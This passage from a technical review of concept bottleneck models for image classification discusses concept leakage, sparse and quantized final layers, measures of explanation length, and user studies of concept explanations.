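The proof assumes that both layers are linear and that the last layer is free to give every concept a weight. If the model instead rounds each concept score to yes or no, or passes it through a curve that flattens extreme values, the equations above no longer hold exactly. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but a linear layer is easy enough to train that training will usually find good ones.

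Common practice is close to these assumptions. For CUB, De Santis and colleagues used ResNet-18, which has 512 outputs, so LF-CBM's 208 concepts and M-CBM's 278 fall below the threshold. For ImageNet, they used the larger ResNet-50, which has 2,048 outputs, so LF-CBM's 4,523 concepts and M-CBM's 2,648 exceed it. At the vocabulary sizes designers choose for ImageNet, high accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good unless something else restricts the last layer.

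### Random concepts in practice

Srivastava and colleagues tested this by leaving the concept layer at its random starting values and training only the last layer. They compared the result with LF-CBM and their own model, VLG-CBM. To build VLG-CBM, they asked a language model to list each class's visual features, then used the object detector Grounding DINO to look for them in the photographs. The features it found became the labels for training the concept layer.

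For a fair comparison, they gave every model the same NEC, the average number of non-zero weights per class. With 200 bird species, an NEC of 5 allows 1,000 non-zero weights in total. To reach a given NEC, they trained the last layer with a penalty on its weights, relaxed the penalty until the count was close to the target, and then removed the smallest remaining weights.

| Dataset and backbone | Random, NEC 5 | LF-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | Random, average of NEC 5–30 | VLG-CBM, average of NEC 5–30 |
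|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% | 73.44% | 75.82% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% | 61.97% | 73.98% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% | 40.13% | 66.03% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% | 39.63% | 62.70% |

Random concepts give higher accuracy when the last layer can use more of them. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, VLG-CBM leads the random layer by almost 32 percentage points at an NEC of 5, but by only 12 when accuracy is averaged over six NEC settings from 5 to 30. This supports Srivastava and colleagues' use of a low NEC to limit leakage.

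The first row shows that a low NEC doesn't always stop random concepts from scoring well. With only five random concepts per species, the model identified 69% of the birds correctly, 15 points better than LF-CBM with its meaningfully named concepts. This is probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise the 200 species. Its outputs separate them so well that 512 random mixtures of those outputs include five useful ones for each species. With the CLIP backbone, which had no special training on these birds, the random layer got only 25%.

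Limiting NEC also differs from limiting the vocabulary. The LM4CV design uses a small vocabulary and gives every class a weight for every concept, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five concepts for all 200 species. It scored 3.63% on CUB, far below the random layer. VLG-CBM can choose a different five for each species from a list of hundreds.

### How a named concept carries other information

Random concepts show that the last layer's predictions need not depend on the concepts' names at all. Leakage is harder to notice when the concepts are real and the network has learned them properly. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a case in which the concepts should have been useless.

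In one experiment, the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data excluded every 4 and 5, so the correct value of both concepts was "no" for every image. Since odd and even digits were equally common, a classifier given only these values could do no better than the 50% accuracy of guessing.

They trained a network to predict the two concepts first, without any information about the odd-or-even task. Then they froze it and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the first network's two outputs. The second network reached 69%.

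The extra information came through because the first network output each concept as a probability instead of a yes or no. Its "is a 4" probability was a little higher for digits that looked somewhat like a 4 than for those that looked nothing like one. This output was strongly correlated (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. A person reading the explanation would see that the model classified a digit as odd based on its "is a 4" score, even though the dataset contained no 4s.

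The networks in this experiment were not linear and had just two concepts, so leakage doesn't depend on the k ≥ d result. But a wider concept layer makes leakage worse. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by dividing the space of images at random. As they added more of these meaningless concepts, accuracy on the odd-or-even task approached the 99% achieved by a network that took the pixels as input.

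Having too few concepts also causes leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which the answer depended on three independent concepts, then trained a model with only two of them. This time they trained the concepts and the final answer together. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of the two concepts. The model's values for the two concepts also encoded the third, and either one predicted it with a score of about 0.75. A short list therefore doesn't prevent leakage, because when a task needs more concepts than the list contains, a model can score higher by encoding the missing ones in the listed ones.

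Replacing probabilities with yes-or-no values removes the intermediate values that carried the information in the digit experiment. But random yes-or-no concepts also became more predictive as their number grew, though more slowly. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried "concept whitening", which removes correlations between concepts during training, and could still predict each concept from the others' representations. Concepts can be uncorrelated and still be statistically related in other ways.

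Leakage may also explain why concepts that a photograph can't show can seem to work. Language models have included "loud music" in concept lists for image classifiers, and "warm to the touch" in lists for skin lesions. A trained concept layer gives every photograph a score for warmth, but that score doesn't measure temperature.

### Weights that the data do not settle

The weights can mislead a reader even when every activation means what its name suggests. Suppose an animal classifier has the concepts "has fur" and "is a mammal", and in all its training photographs the two are either both present or both absent. Here are three possible pairs of weights for the class "dog", with the scores they produce:

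| Weight of "has fur" | Weight of "is a mammal" | Both present | Both absent | A mammal without fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

The three models agree on every training photograph, because only the sum of the two weights affects those scores. But their explanations differ. In the first model, being a mammal is irrelevant. In the second, it matters as much as fur, and in the third, it is evidence against a dog. The models would therefore give three different scores for a hairless cat, and the training data don't show which is right.

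In practice, the penalty on the weights determines which weights the model learns. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values rules out (5, −3), where the sum is 8, but treats (2, 0) and (1, 1) as equal. De Santis and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues both use this kind of penalty plus a small term for the squared weights, which favors (1, 1). The reader then sees two equal contributions, but the equality results from the choice of penalty and isn't evidence about dogs.

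A large vocabulary creates the same problem for purely mathematical reasons. If the concept scores are c = Az and k is greater than d, the k scores always lie in a space of only d dimensions, so there are k − d independent ways to change a class's weights without affecting its score for any image. For LF-CBM on ImageNet, there are 4,523 − 2,048 = 2,475 such ways per class, and for M-CBM there are 600. No photograph could settle the choice between these weights, as one of a hairless cat could for fur and mammals, because they give the same class score for every possible z.

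The differences appear when a person changes a concept by hand. Turning off "has fur" for a photograph in which both concepts are present lowers the score by 2, 1 or 5, depending on which of the three models is used. Edits like this create combinations of concept scores that no image produces, so the training data don't determine how the model should respond to them.

### Accuracy from wrong concepts

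The experiments so far show that a model can be accurate with bad concepts. Panousis and Marcos measured how often this happens in ordinary concept bottleneck models. They used CUB and SUN, a dataset of about 14,000 scene photographs in 700 classes with 102 labelled attributes. Because people have labelled the attributes of these photographs, we can check whether the concepts a model uses are actually there.

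Their metric, Clarity, combines three numbers between 0 and 1. Sparsity (S) is the share of concepts that are inactive for a given image. Precision (P) is the share of active concepts that the human labels confirm. Accuracy (A) is the usual share of correct classifications. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, accuracy and precision, so it stays close to the smallest of the three. A model with sparsity and accuracy of 0.99 but precision of 0.05 has a Clarity of about 0.14, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.68.

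Panousis and Marcos compared two ways of obtaining concept activations. One uses CLIP's judgement of how well an attribute's name matches the photograph. The other trains a predictor on the human labels. They combined each with several methods for switching off most of the concepts, separately for each image. These are some of the results for CUB, with the same large CLIP network supplying the image features throughout:

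| Source of concepts | Method for switching concepts off | Accuracy | Active concepts per image | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP matching | Penalty on the number active (ℓ₀) | 83.2% | About 51 of 312 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP matching | On-off probabilities (Bernoulli) | 76.4% | About 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Predictor trained on labels | On-off probabilities (Bernoulli) | 77.5% | About 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

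The most accurate model in the table has the worst concepts. It uses about 51 for a typical bird, of which about 8 are correct. Its precision of 15.3% is only slightly better than the 10% or so expected from picking attributes at random. CLIP on its own was also little better than chance at recognising these attributes. The classifier still named the right species 83% of the time, presumably because the wrong attributes formed a consistent pattern for each species.

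The reconstructed 2020 design shows the trade-off within a single model. Its predictor gives each attribute a probability, and Panousis and Marcos varied the minimum probability for an attribute to count as active. When the minimum was low enough that almost every attribute counted, accuracy was 81% and precision 11%. Raising the minimum to 50% increased precision to 65% but lowered accuracy to 62%. About 19 points of accuracy therefore depended on attributes that were, by the model's own probabilities, more likely absent than present.

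Three published designs did worse. When Panousis and Marcos gave them the CUB attributes as their vocabulary, post-hoc CBM had a precision of 10.9% and Sparse-CBM 10.0%, about what random selection would achieve. LF-CBM reached 74% accuracy with a precision of 0.06%. That precision is far below chance, probably because of how Panousis and Marcos converted LF-CBM's weights into a list of active concepts. They counted a concept as active if its contribution was large in either direction, so the list can include concepts that LF-CBM used because they were absent.

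The human labels are imperfect too. De Santis and colleagues point out that a single non-expert labelled each CUB attribute, and that some distinctions, such as a red belly versus a rufous (reddish-brown) one, are a matter of opinion. Some of the concepts counted as wrong may therefore be right. But label errors affect every model, so they cannot easily explain a gap as large as the one between 18% and 54%.

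To test whether Clarity matches people's impressions, Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people online. Each saw 30 bird photographs along with a model's active concepts and their contributions, coloured green for support and red for opposition. They judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from "almost sure it's wrong" (−2) to "almost sure it's right" (+2). A model's "trust" was its average score.

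Trust averaged 0.79 for models with trained predictors and −0.03 for those with CLIP matching. Across the eight models in the study, trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision alone, and 0.63 with sparsity. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

The study shows that people are more confident in a model whose stated concepts match the picture. The analysis compares models by average trust, not by how often participants judged correctly, so it doesn't show whether they could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. If anything, the negative correlation suggests that participants trusted the more accurate models less. The formula adds little beyond precision, which was the lowest of its three components in nearly all the models and so influenced the result most. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave the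 same correlation.

### How much better labels and stricter training help

Supporters of concept bottlenecks can reply that these failures come from careless construction. Most of the worst results involve CLIP's concept predictions or unrestricted last layers. A designer could replace those predictions with proper labels, train the concepts separately from the final task, and limit how many concepts each class uses.

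The Clarity results partly support this reply. Switching from CLIP matching to a predictor trained on human labels raised precision on CUB from 18.2% to 53.8% and accuracy by about a point. On SUN, precision rose from 13.1% to 34.5%, but accuracy fell by almost six points. Good labels help, but even with them, about half of the active concepts on CUB and two-thirds on SUN were wrong. Few large datasets have such labels. De Santis and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's labels on CUB agreed with the human ones 69% of the time when it was shown example images of each concept.

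Labels can also introduce leakage. VLG-CBM beat the random layer on every dataset and seemed to combine good labels with a strict limit on concepts, but its object detector checks for a concept only in photographs of the classes that the language model associated with it. If "yellow flanks" is listed for only one species, the detector never checks other birds for yellow flanks, so a network that learns this concept learns little more than to recognise that species.

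De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and ran the rest of the VLG-CBM procedure as before. The model was nearly as accurate as the original classifier while using only one or two meaningless concepts per prediction. A low NEC does not prevent this, because the last layer can predict a class from a single concept that acts as a class label. When the researchers had the detector check every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real names.

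PS-CBM labels its concepts similarly, counting a concept as present only in photographs of the classes assigned to it. Concepts that several classes share should leak less, but a concept assigned to a single class has the same weakness as VLG-CBM's concepts. This could partly explain why PS-CBM is more accurate in the first table than the classifier without concepts.

M-CBM avoids the problem, because its labels don't depend on the class. De Santis and colleagues compared it with other models at a fixed number of contributing concepts (NCC), the average number needed to account for 95% of a class score when signs are ignored. The figures below are for an NCC of 5:

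| Model | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.67% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM with every photograph checked | 69.12% | Too expensive to run |
| LF-CBM | 58.08% | 62.20% |

With explanations this short, M-CBM is only three or four points less accurate than the original classifier. In the bird experiment, its real concepts also did better than random words, which suggests that what the names refer to affects the result. But with longer explanations, at an NCC of 10 or more, M-CBM was about as accurate with random words as with real concepts.

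Strict training therefore reduces leakage mainly when it keeps explanations very short. De Santis and colleagues found that even with very short explanations, models trained on random words did much better than chance. They add that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a network has learned a concept as intended, because how the network gets from image to concept is still opaque.

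## Showing only a few concepts out of many

A model with thousands of concepts can still give short explanations. Designers can either remove most of the weights between concepts and classes, or keep them and show only a few concepts for each prediction. Removing a weight stops that concept from affecting the class's score, but under the second method, concepts left out of the explanation can still affect it.

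### Removing weights from the last layer

Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replace only the last layer of a trained network. Their method needs the network's features for each training example and the correct labels. It produces a series of last layers, from one that uses no features to one that uses them all, and the designer picks one that is sparse enough or accurate enough for the job.

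The method is called the elastic net. It adds a penalty to the classification error:

λ[α Σ|w| + (1 − α) ½ Σw²].

The first term produces the zeros because its penalty per unit of weight stays the same however small the weight is. A feature that reduces the error by less than this penalty gets no weight. The squared term's penalty per unit shrinks as a weight approaches zero, so on its own it would leave thousands of tiny weights. De Santis and colleagues, who use the elastic net for M-CBM, set α to 0.99 and adjust λ until the explanations are as short as they want.

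The elastic net works badly on the raw features of an ordinary network. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) applied it to the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. With at most five features per class on average, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 58.0%.

Their own model, Q-SENN, also changes the features. The "Q" stands for "quantized", meaning that the weights can take only a few values. The procedure has four steps:

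1. Train an ordinary network, with a penalty that discourages important features from all responding to the same part of the image.
2. Select 50 of its features.
3. Fit a last layer to them with the elastic net and keep only the largest weights, five per class on average. Replace each of these with +a or −a, where a is their average size.
4. Freeze this layer and retrain the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them.

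Steps 3 and 4 run four times and produce a table in which every entry is a plus, a minus or a blank. Q-SENN uses the same table for every image, whereas the original SENN's weights depend on the input. Q-SENN reaches 74.3% on ImageNet. An earlier model from the same group reached 72.7% by adapting its features to a sparse layer, without quantizing the weights or repeating the cycle. Most of the improvement over 58.0% therefore comes from this adaptation.

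Using more features helps a little. On cropped bird photographs, accuracy rose from 84.7% with 50 features to 86.4% with 202, with each class using five features in both cases. Short explanations can also improve accuracy when the training data are misleading. In the TravelingBirds dataset, each species has a typical background in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. Q-SENN identified 67.3% of the test birds, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary network, probably because Q-SENN had less capacity to learn the backgrounds.

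Q-SENN uses 50 features for 1,000 classes, far fewer than the earlier pattern of about one concept per class. This is possible because there are more than two million ways to choose five features out of 50. But PS-CBM and M-CBM train their concept layers to match named concepts, while Q-SENN's network can adjust its features until the assigned combinations distinguish the classes. A Q-SENN feature might therefore end up responding to several unrelated things without making the table any longer.

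Norrenbrock and colleagues name the features afterwards, using CLIP to find the attribute that best fits the images in which a feature is active. They checked these names against the human labels for CUB. On average, the attribute CLIP ranked first was only the 43rd best match among the 312 attributes, compared with about 157th for a random pick. CLIP did better within a single type of attribute, such as wing colour, where its top-ranked attribute placed between second and third on average. They acknowledge that only experiments with people can measure how interpretable the model is.

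### Choosing concepts for each photograph

*Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents SCOM, a model that chooses a different set of concepts for each input. SCOM takes all the concept activations for a photograph and the number of concepts the user wants to see. It returns that many concepts and a prediction based only on them.

To make this possible, they train the final classifier on random subsets of concepts. It receives zeros in place of the activations of hidden concepts, plus a list of which concepts are hidden, so that it can distinguish a hidden concept from an absent one. When the model is in use, an algorithm starts with all the concepts and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the classifier most certain of its answer.

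On CUB, SCOM was 76.1% accurate with six concepts and 75.3% with all 28. Using only six is less restrictive than it sounds, because each concept is a group of yes-or-no attributes, such as all the possible wing colours. The 28 groups contain 112 attributes, so six contain about 24. Barker and colleagues also gave every bird of a species the same labels, which makes it easier to identify the species from a few concepts.

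The final classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers rather than a weighted sum, so a reader learns which six concepts it used but not how much each one counted or in which direction. The selection also takes much more computation with a large vocabulary. Cutting 28 concepts to six takes 385 trial predictions per photograph, and cutting 10,000 to six would take about 50 million. Starting with an empty list and adding concepts would take only about 60,000, but that version was less accurate.

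Barker and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the relevant concepts for 30 bird photographs each. SCOM was less accurate with their choices than with random concepts, whatever the length of the list. The participants often chose shape and bill length, which the algorithm rarely chose, and avoided concepts such as nape colour that some of them found hard to understand. They were not bird experts, and the test measured how useful the concepts were to the model, not to them. Still, the result suggests that the shortest accurate list may consist of concepts that ordinary users would not choose.

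### Listing the largest contributions

The simplest method leaves the model as it is. A program calculates every concept's contribution to one prediction, sorts them by size and shows the first few. For a wedding photograph that M-CBM correctly classified as "bridegroom", De Santis and colleagues give this list:

| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet | +4.07 |
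| Group of people in celebratory or formal attire | +2.06 |
| Men's suit jacket with dress shirt and necktie | +1.62 |
| Wedding dress bodice and upper skirt | +1.27 |
| Standing person in formal or distinctive clothing | +0.46 |
| Sum of all 2,643 other concepts | +0.26 |

The list is easy to read, and it shows that the main evidence for the prediction "bridegroom" is the concept "bride". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a similar ranking for generated text, based on the sum of each concept's contributions over a short passage.

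NCC, the measure that De Santis and colleagues introduced to compare models at equal explanation lengths, comes from lists like this one. For one image and one class, they sort the contributions by size, ignoring signs, so that u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₖ. They then find the smallest m for which

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ ≥ τ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ).

NCC is the average of m over all images and classes. They set τ to 0.95. In the lender's table, the four largest contributions make up 93% of the total size, so reaching 95% takes all five. Four would be enough if τ were 0.9.

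The older measure, NEC, counts non-zero weights per class. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to 15 concepts. But pictures in one class can vary widely. ImageNet's pineapples may be peeled or growing in a field, so a model may need many concepts to recognise them all, though only a few for each photograph. NCC allows for this. On the seven types of skin lesion, M-CBM reaches 72.8% accuracy with 47 concepts at an NCC of 5, and 69.4% with 29 concepts at an NEC of 5. On ImageNet, where a limit per class restricts the vocabulary much less, the difference in accuracy is only one percentage point.

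Because NCC is an average, some predictions need longer lists of concepts than the reported value. It also averages over every class, and for an ImageNet photograph, 999 of the 1,000 scores belong to classes the model did not choose. De Santis and colleagues note that one could calculate NCC for the predicted class alone, which would be closer to what a reader sees.

The next table shows how much accuracy each model keeps with short explanations. The bird results come from different networks and image sizes, so the useful comparison is within each row.

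| Model | Dataset | Length of explanation | Accuracy | With more concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net on raw features | ImageNet | At most 5 per class, from 2,048 | 58.0% | – | 76.1% |
| Q-SENN | CUB | 5 per class, from 50 | 85.9% | – | 86.7% |
| Q-SENN | ImageNet | 5 per class, from 50 | 74.3% | – | 76.1% |
| SCOM | CUB | 6 per photograph, from 28 | 76.1% | 75.3% (all 28) | – |
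| M-CBM | CUB | NCC of 5, from 278 | 73.7% | 74.2% (average of NCC 5–30) | 76.7% |
| M-CBM | ImageNet | NCC of 5, from 2,648 | 72.2% | 73.6% (average of NCC 5–30) | 76.2% |

Short explanations therefore lower accuracy by about one to four points when designers build the model for them, compared with 18 points for the elastic net on raw features. At an NEC of 5, M-CBM scores 71.2% on ImageNet, 13 points more than the elastic net with a similar limit and the same type of network. M-CBM's concept layer is linear, so it adds no information to the network's 2,048 features, but it rearranges that information so that a class needs fewer terms.

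There are two ways to limit an explanation to five concepts: make the last layer sparse, or list only the top five concepts from a wider layer. If a class in the sparse layer has only five non-zero weights, those five concepts determine its whole score, apart from a constant, for every photograph. A top-five list from a wider layer changes with each photograph, and the unlisted concepts still affect the score. But the model picks the class with the highest score, so even with five weights per class, fully explaining why it chose one ImageNet class over all the others involves about 5,000 weights.

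### How much a short list leaves out

Whether ten concepts are enough depends on how quickly the contributions shrink down the list. As an illustration, suppose all the contributions are positive and the i-th largest is 1/i, so that the second is half the first and the tenth is a tenth of it. Alternatively, suppose they shrink faster, as 1/i². The table shows the results for 1,000 concepts and for 33,732, a number closer to the scale of a language model's vocabulary:

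| Size of i-th contribution | k | Covered by top 10 | Covered by top 32 | Concepts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i | 1,000 | 39% | 54% | About 690 |
| 1/i | 33,732 | 27% | 37% | About 19,500 |
| 1/i² | 1,000 | 94% | 98% | 12 |
| 1/i² | 33,732 | 94% | 98% | 12 |

In the 1/i² case, a person could read just twelve concepts, however large the vocabulary is. In the 1/i case, the ten largest contributions are just as large, but the thousands of small ones add up to more than those ten combined.

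Few papers publish the full curve for a real model, but some measurements give an idea of its shape. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the largest contribution averages 3.2% of the total, ignoring signs. The top ten therefore cover at most 32% on average. Under the 1/i pattern they would cover 36%, so this network's evidence is spread even more thinly than in the pessimistic rows of the table.

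Another ResNet-50, with different trained weights but also 2,048 features, has a largest share of 44%, so the number of features alone doesn't determine how long the tail is. But Norrenbrock and colleagues consider this second network less interpretable, because the elastic net needs only about 1.1 of its features per class. Its features already act as class detectors, so a short list of them explains little. Q-SENN's largest share is 30.7%, not far above the 20% that each of five equal contributions would have.

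The features in those networks have no names, but *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports a test with named concepts on 100 ImageNet classes. Removing the most influential concept changed 5.9% of predictions, and removing the top ten changed 16.9%. For the other 83%, the remaining concepts were enough to produce the same prediction.

The drops in the score are also hard to reconcile with a tail of contributions that fades quickly, although removing concepts together isn't quite the same as measuring their contributions. Removing the first concept lowered the score by 0.031 on average, and removing the sixth to tenth lowered it by about 0.020 each. These later drops were about 65% as large as the first, whereas the 1/i pattern would make them 13%.

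In M-CBM, about five concepts cover 95% of a score on average, but only because a penalty during training concentrated the score in a few concepts. For a model trained without such a penalty, it is safest to assume that a top-ten list omits much of the score, and the explanation should state how much.

A list of concepts can also guarantee a prediction without accounting for most of the score. If the listed concepts put "woodpecker" three points ahead of the next class, and the remaining concepts can change that lead by at most two, the prediction will stay the same. In logic, a prime implicant is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a conclusion. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) counts how many of the concepts in each class score belong to such a set. In ordinary linear CBMs with an NEC of 10, the average was 3.8 for CIFAR-10 but 9.2 for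 a dataset with two classes of birds, where nearly all the concepts were needed. A prediction involves several class scores, so these averages don't give the length of a full explanation.

### Contributions that cancel out

The illustration assumed positive contributions, but real lists contain negative ones. In an example from *CE-FAM* (2025), the concept "yellow" counts strongly against "indigo bunting", a blue bird, because yellow is typical of goldfinches. Suppose "blue plumage" contributes +6 to a score, "yellow" −5 and "small beak" +1, for a total of 2:

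| Concepts shown | Share of the score, with signs | Share of the total size, without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Blue plumage | 300% | 50% |
| Blue plumage, yellow | 50% | 92% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

When contributions keep their signs, adding a concept to the list can lower its coverage, and coverage near 100% may be a coincidence. The last line of the bridegroom list can also hide large contributions that cancel out. The other 2,643 concepts add up to +0.26, but that sum could consist of a few tiny contributions or of +3.26 and −3.00. In the second case, changing one of the hidden concepts might have a large and unexpected effect.

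Ignoring signs, as NCC does, prevents large contributions from disappearing in this way. But the result then depends on weights that the data may not determine. In the earlier example of "has fur" and "is a mammal", weights of 1 and 1 gave a dog the same score of 2 as weights of 5 and −3. If a third concept contributes another 2, its share is 50% with the first pair of weights and 20% with the second.

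Negative activations cause a different problem. An absent concept can support a class, and lists often show this as "NOT". For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the four strongest reasons listed for a version of VLG-CBM were "NOT red shoulders", "NOT stocky body", "NOT large black spider" and "NOT small blue green body". All four support the right answer, but almost any bird photograph lacks a large black spider. With a big vocabulary, most concepts are absent from any given picture, so absences can easily fill the list.

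### Grouping concepts and classes

A hierarchy lets a person start with a broad explanation and ask for details only where needed. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Q-SENN, includes such a hierarchy. Each class again uses five of 50 features, but the weights are only 0 or 1 and the model replaces negative activations with zero. Features therefore can't lower a class's score, so their contributions never cancel. The model reaches 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet, less than one percentage point below the ordinary network.

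The explanation for each photograph is a tree. It starts with the predicted class's most active feature and all the classes that share it, then narrows to the classes that also share the second most active feature, and so on. In the paper's example, a model with three features per class is given a photograph of a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is pale and hard to see. Two features are clearly active, and five species of black bird share them. The third, which detects red eyes, is barely active. The model can stop at the second level and narrow the prediction to these five species, and the tree shows what evidence is missing.

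The researchers use conformal prediction to decide where to stop. This method tests a model on held-out examples, then adjusts the size of its answers so that they include the right class at a chosen rate. At a rate of 88% on CUB, the tree's answers contain 1.22 species on average, compared with 1.16 for a standard conformal method. At 95%, they contain 9.05, compared with 2.41. The birds in the tree's answers are more similar to each other, judging by the human attribute labels, but the answers become much longer when the user wants to be nearly certain. These are calculated measures, so they don't show whether people understand the trees better than plain lists.

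Concepts can also be grouped, like SCOM's 28 groups of attributes. In principle, a model with 1,000 concepts could sort them into 32 groups and show each group's total, covering the entire score in 32 lines. But a total can hide large contributions that cancel out. A total of +0.1 for "wing colours" might combine +3.0 and −2.9, and the reader would have no reason to open that group.

### Why one class and not another

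People often want to know why the model chose one answer over a particular alternative. In a linear model with fixed weights, this contrastive explanation is the difference between two class scores. Apart from any constants, it is

score(A) − score(B) = Σ (wᴬᵢ − wᴮᵢ)cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the activation of concept i. Any concept with the same weight for both classes drops out. If every concept has a different weight for each class, the list has k terms and is no shorter than before. In CHiQPM, two classes that share four of their five features differ by just two terms, one for each class, and those two account for the whole difference. For shiny and bronzed cowbirds, the difference comes down to the red eye.

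Such pairs were rare in the group's previous model, so CHiQPM requires them. It finds the pairs of classes that an ordinary network treats as most similar and forces each pair to share all but one feature. Each class has about one such partner. The pairs also seem reasonable to people. On a measure of whether classes with similar features also have similar human-labelled attributes, CHiQPM scored 75.0 on CUB, compared with 47.9 for the previous model and 23.4 for Q-SENN.

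When two classes are forced to differ by one feature, almost all of the training signal for telling them apart goes to that feature. In the paper's example with typical activations, this signal was about 4,000 times as strong as the signal to the shared features. A red-eye detector could therefore start responding to anything else that distinguishes the bronzed cowbird, and the explanation would still read "red eye". The researchers added a training term that spreads the signal across all of a class's features. On CUB, this raised a measure of agreement with human attributes from 3.0 to 3.8 without lowering accuracy. The term reduces this form of leakage but doesn't rule it out.

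Contrastive explanations can also summarise a model's behaviour over many images. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for small sets of concepts that are enough to produce a behaviour, or whose removal would change it, and counts how many images each set explains. For each of four behaviours, five or fewer sets together explained all the images with at least one of the methods for erasing concepts. Many of the other sets explained only a few images, so an analyst who reads only the most common sets could miss the concepts behind the model's behaviour in unusual cases.

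## What people manage to do with concept explanations

Shortening a list of concepts is worthwhile only if people can do more with the shorter list. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, proposed a limit of 32 concepts per explanation, and other researchers have adopted it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, for example, cites it as a "strict upper bound". Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that explanations of any length can change with the photographs used to produce them, and that their concepts can be harder to recognise than the thing they explain.

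### The photographs behind an explanation

Most of the methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined are post hoc and rely on a probe dataset, a separate collection of photographs with concept labels. The researchers explained a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, once with the probe dataset ADE20k and once with Pascal.

Their simplest method fits a linear model that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels. These are the concepts with the largest weights for three scenes:

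| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |

The network is the same in both columns, but only someone reading the Pascal explanation would think that dogs affect whether it classifies an image as a cornfield.

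Two better-known methods were just as unstable. NetDissect names individual units after the concepts they respond to. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. TCAV represents each concept as a direction inside the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions from the two datasets for each of 32 concepts and found an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. They suspect the results differ because the datasets' contents differ too much (dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's), and recommend probe photographs that resemble the network's training data.

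A concept bottleneck model avoids part of this problem because it uses its weights to make the prediction, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. It still learns what "dog" means from a particular set of labelled photographs. Its concept layer could therefore be similarly unstable, though Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test this.

### Concepts that are harder than the answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts such as bathtubs are harder to recognise than the classes they are used to explain, such as bathrooms. If an explanation for "bathroom" lists a toilet and a bathtub, a reader will probably assume that the network recognised these objects first and used them to identify the room, which is less plausible if the objects are harder to recognise. For each concept, they trained a linear predictor on the features of a standard image network and scored it by normalised average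 precision, which measures how well a predictor ranks images with the concept above images without it, adjusted for how common the concept is.

The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they explain. For the bird dataset CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" itself scored 43.3%, and the five most important concepts in its explanation all scored lower:

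| Concept | Score |
|---|---|
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

The comparison slightly favours the classes, because their scores come from networks trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a simple predictor using general-purpose features. But using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. A network could even be inferring the bathtub from the bathroom, in which case an explanation that uses the bathtub to account for the bathroom prediction has the order backwards.

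### Where the limit of 32 comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Most knew little about machine learning. Each person looked at ten photographs. Three of the four groups had a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each one as present or absent. Software added up the weights of the concepts marked present and displayed a running score for each of four scenes. The participants then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

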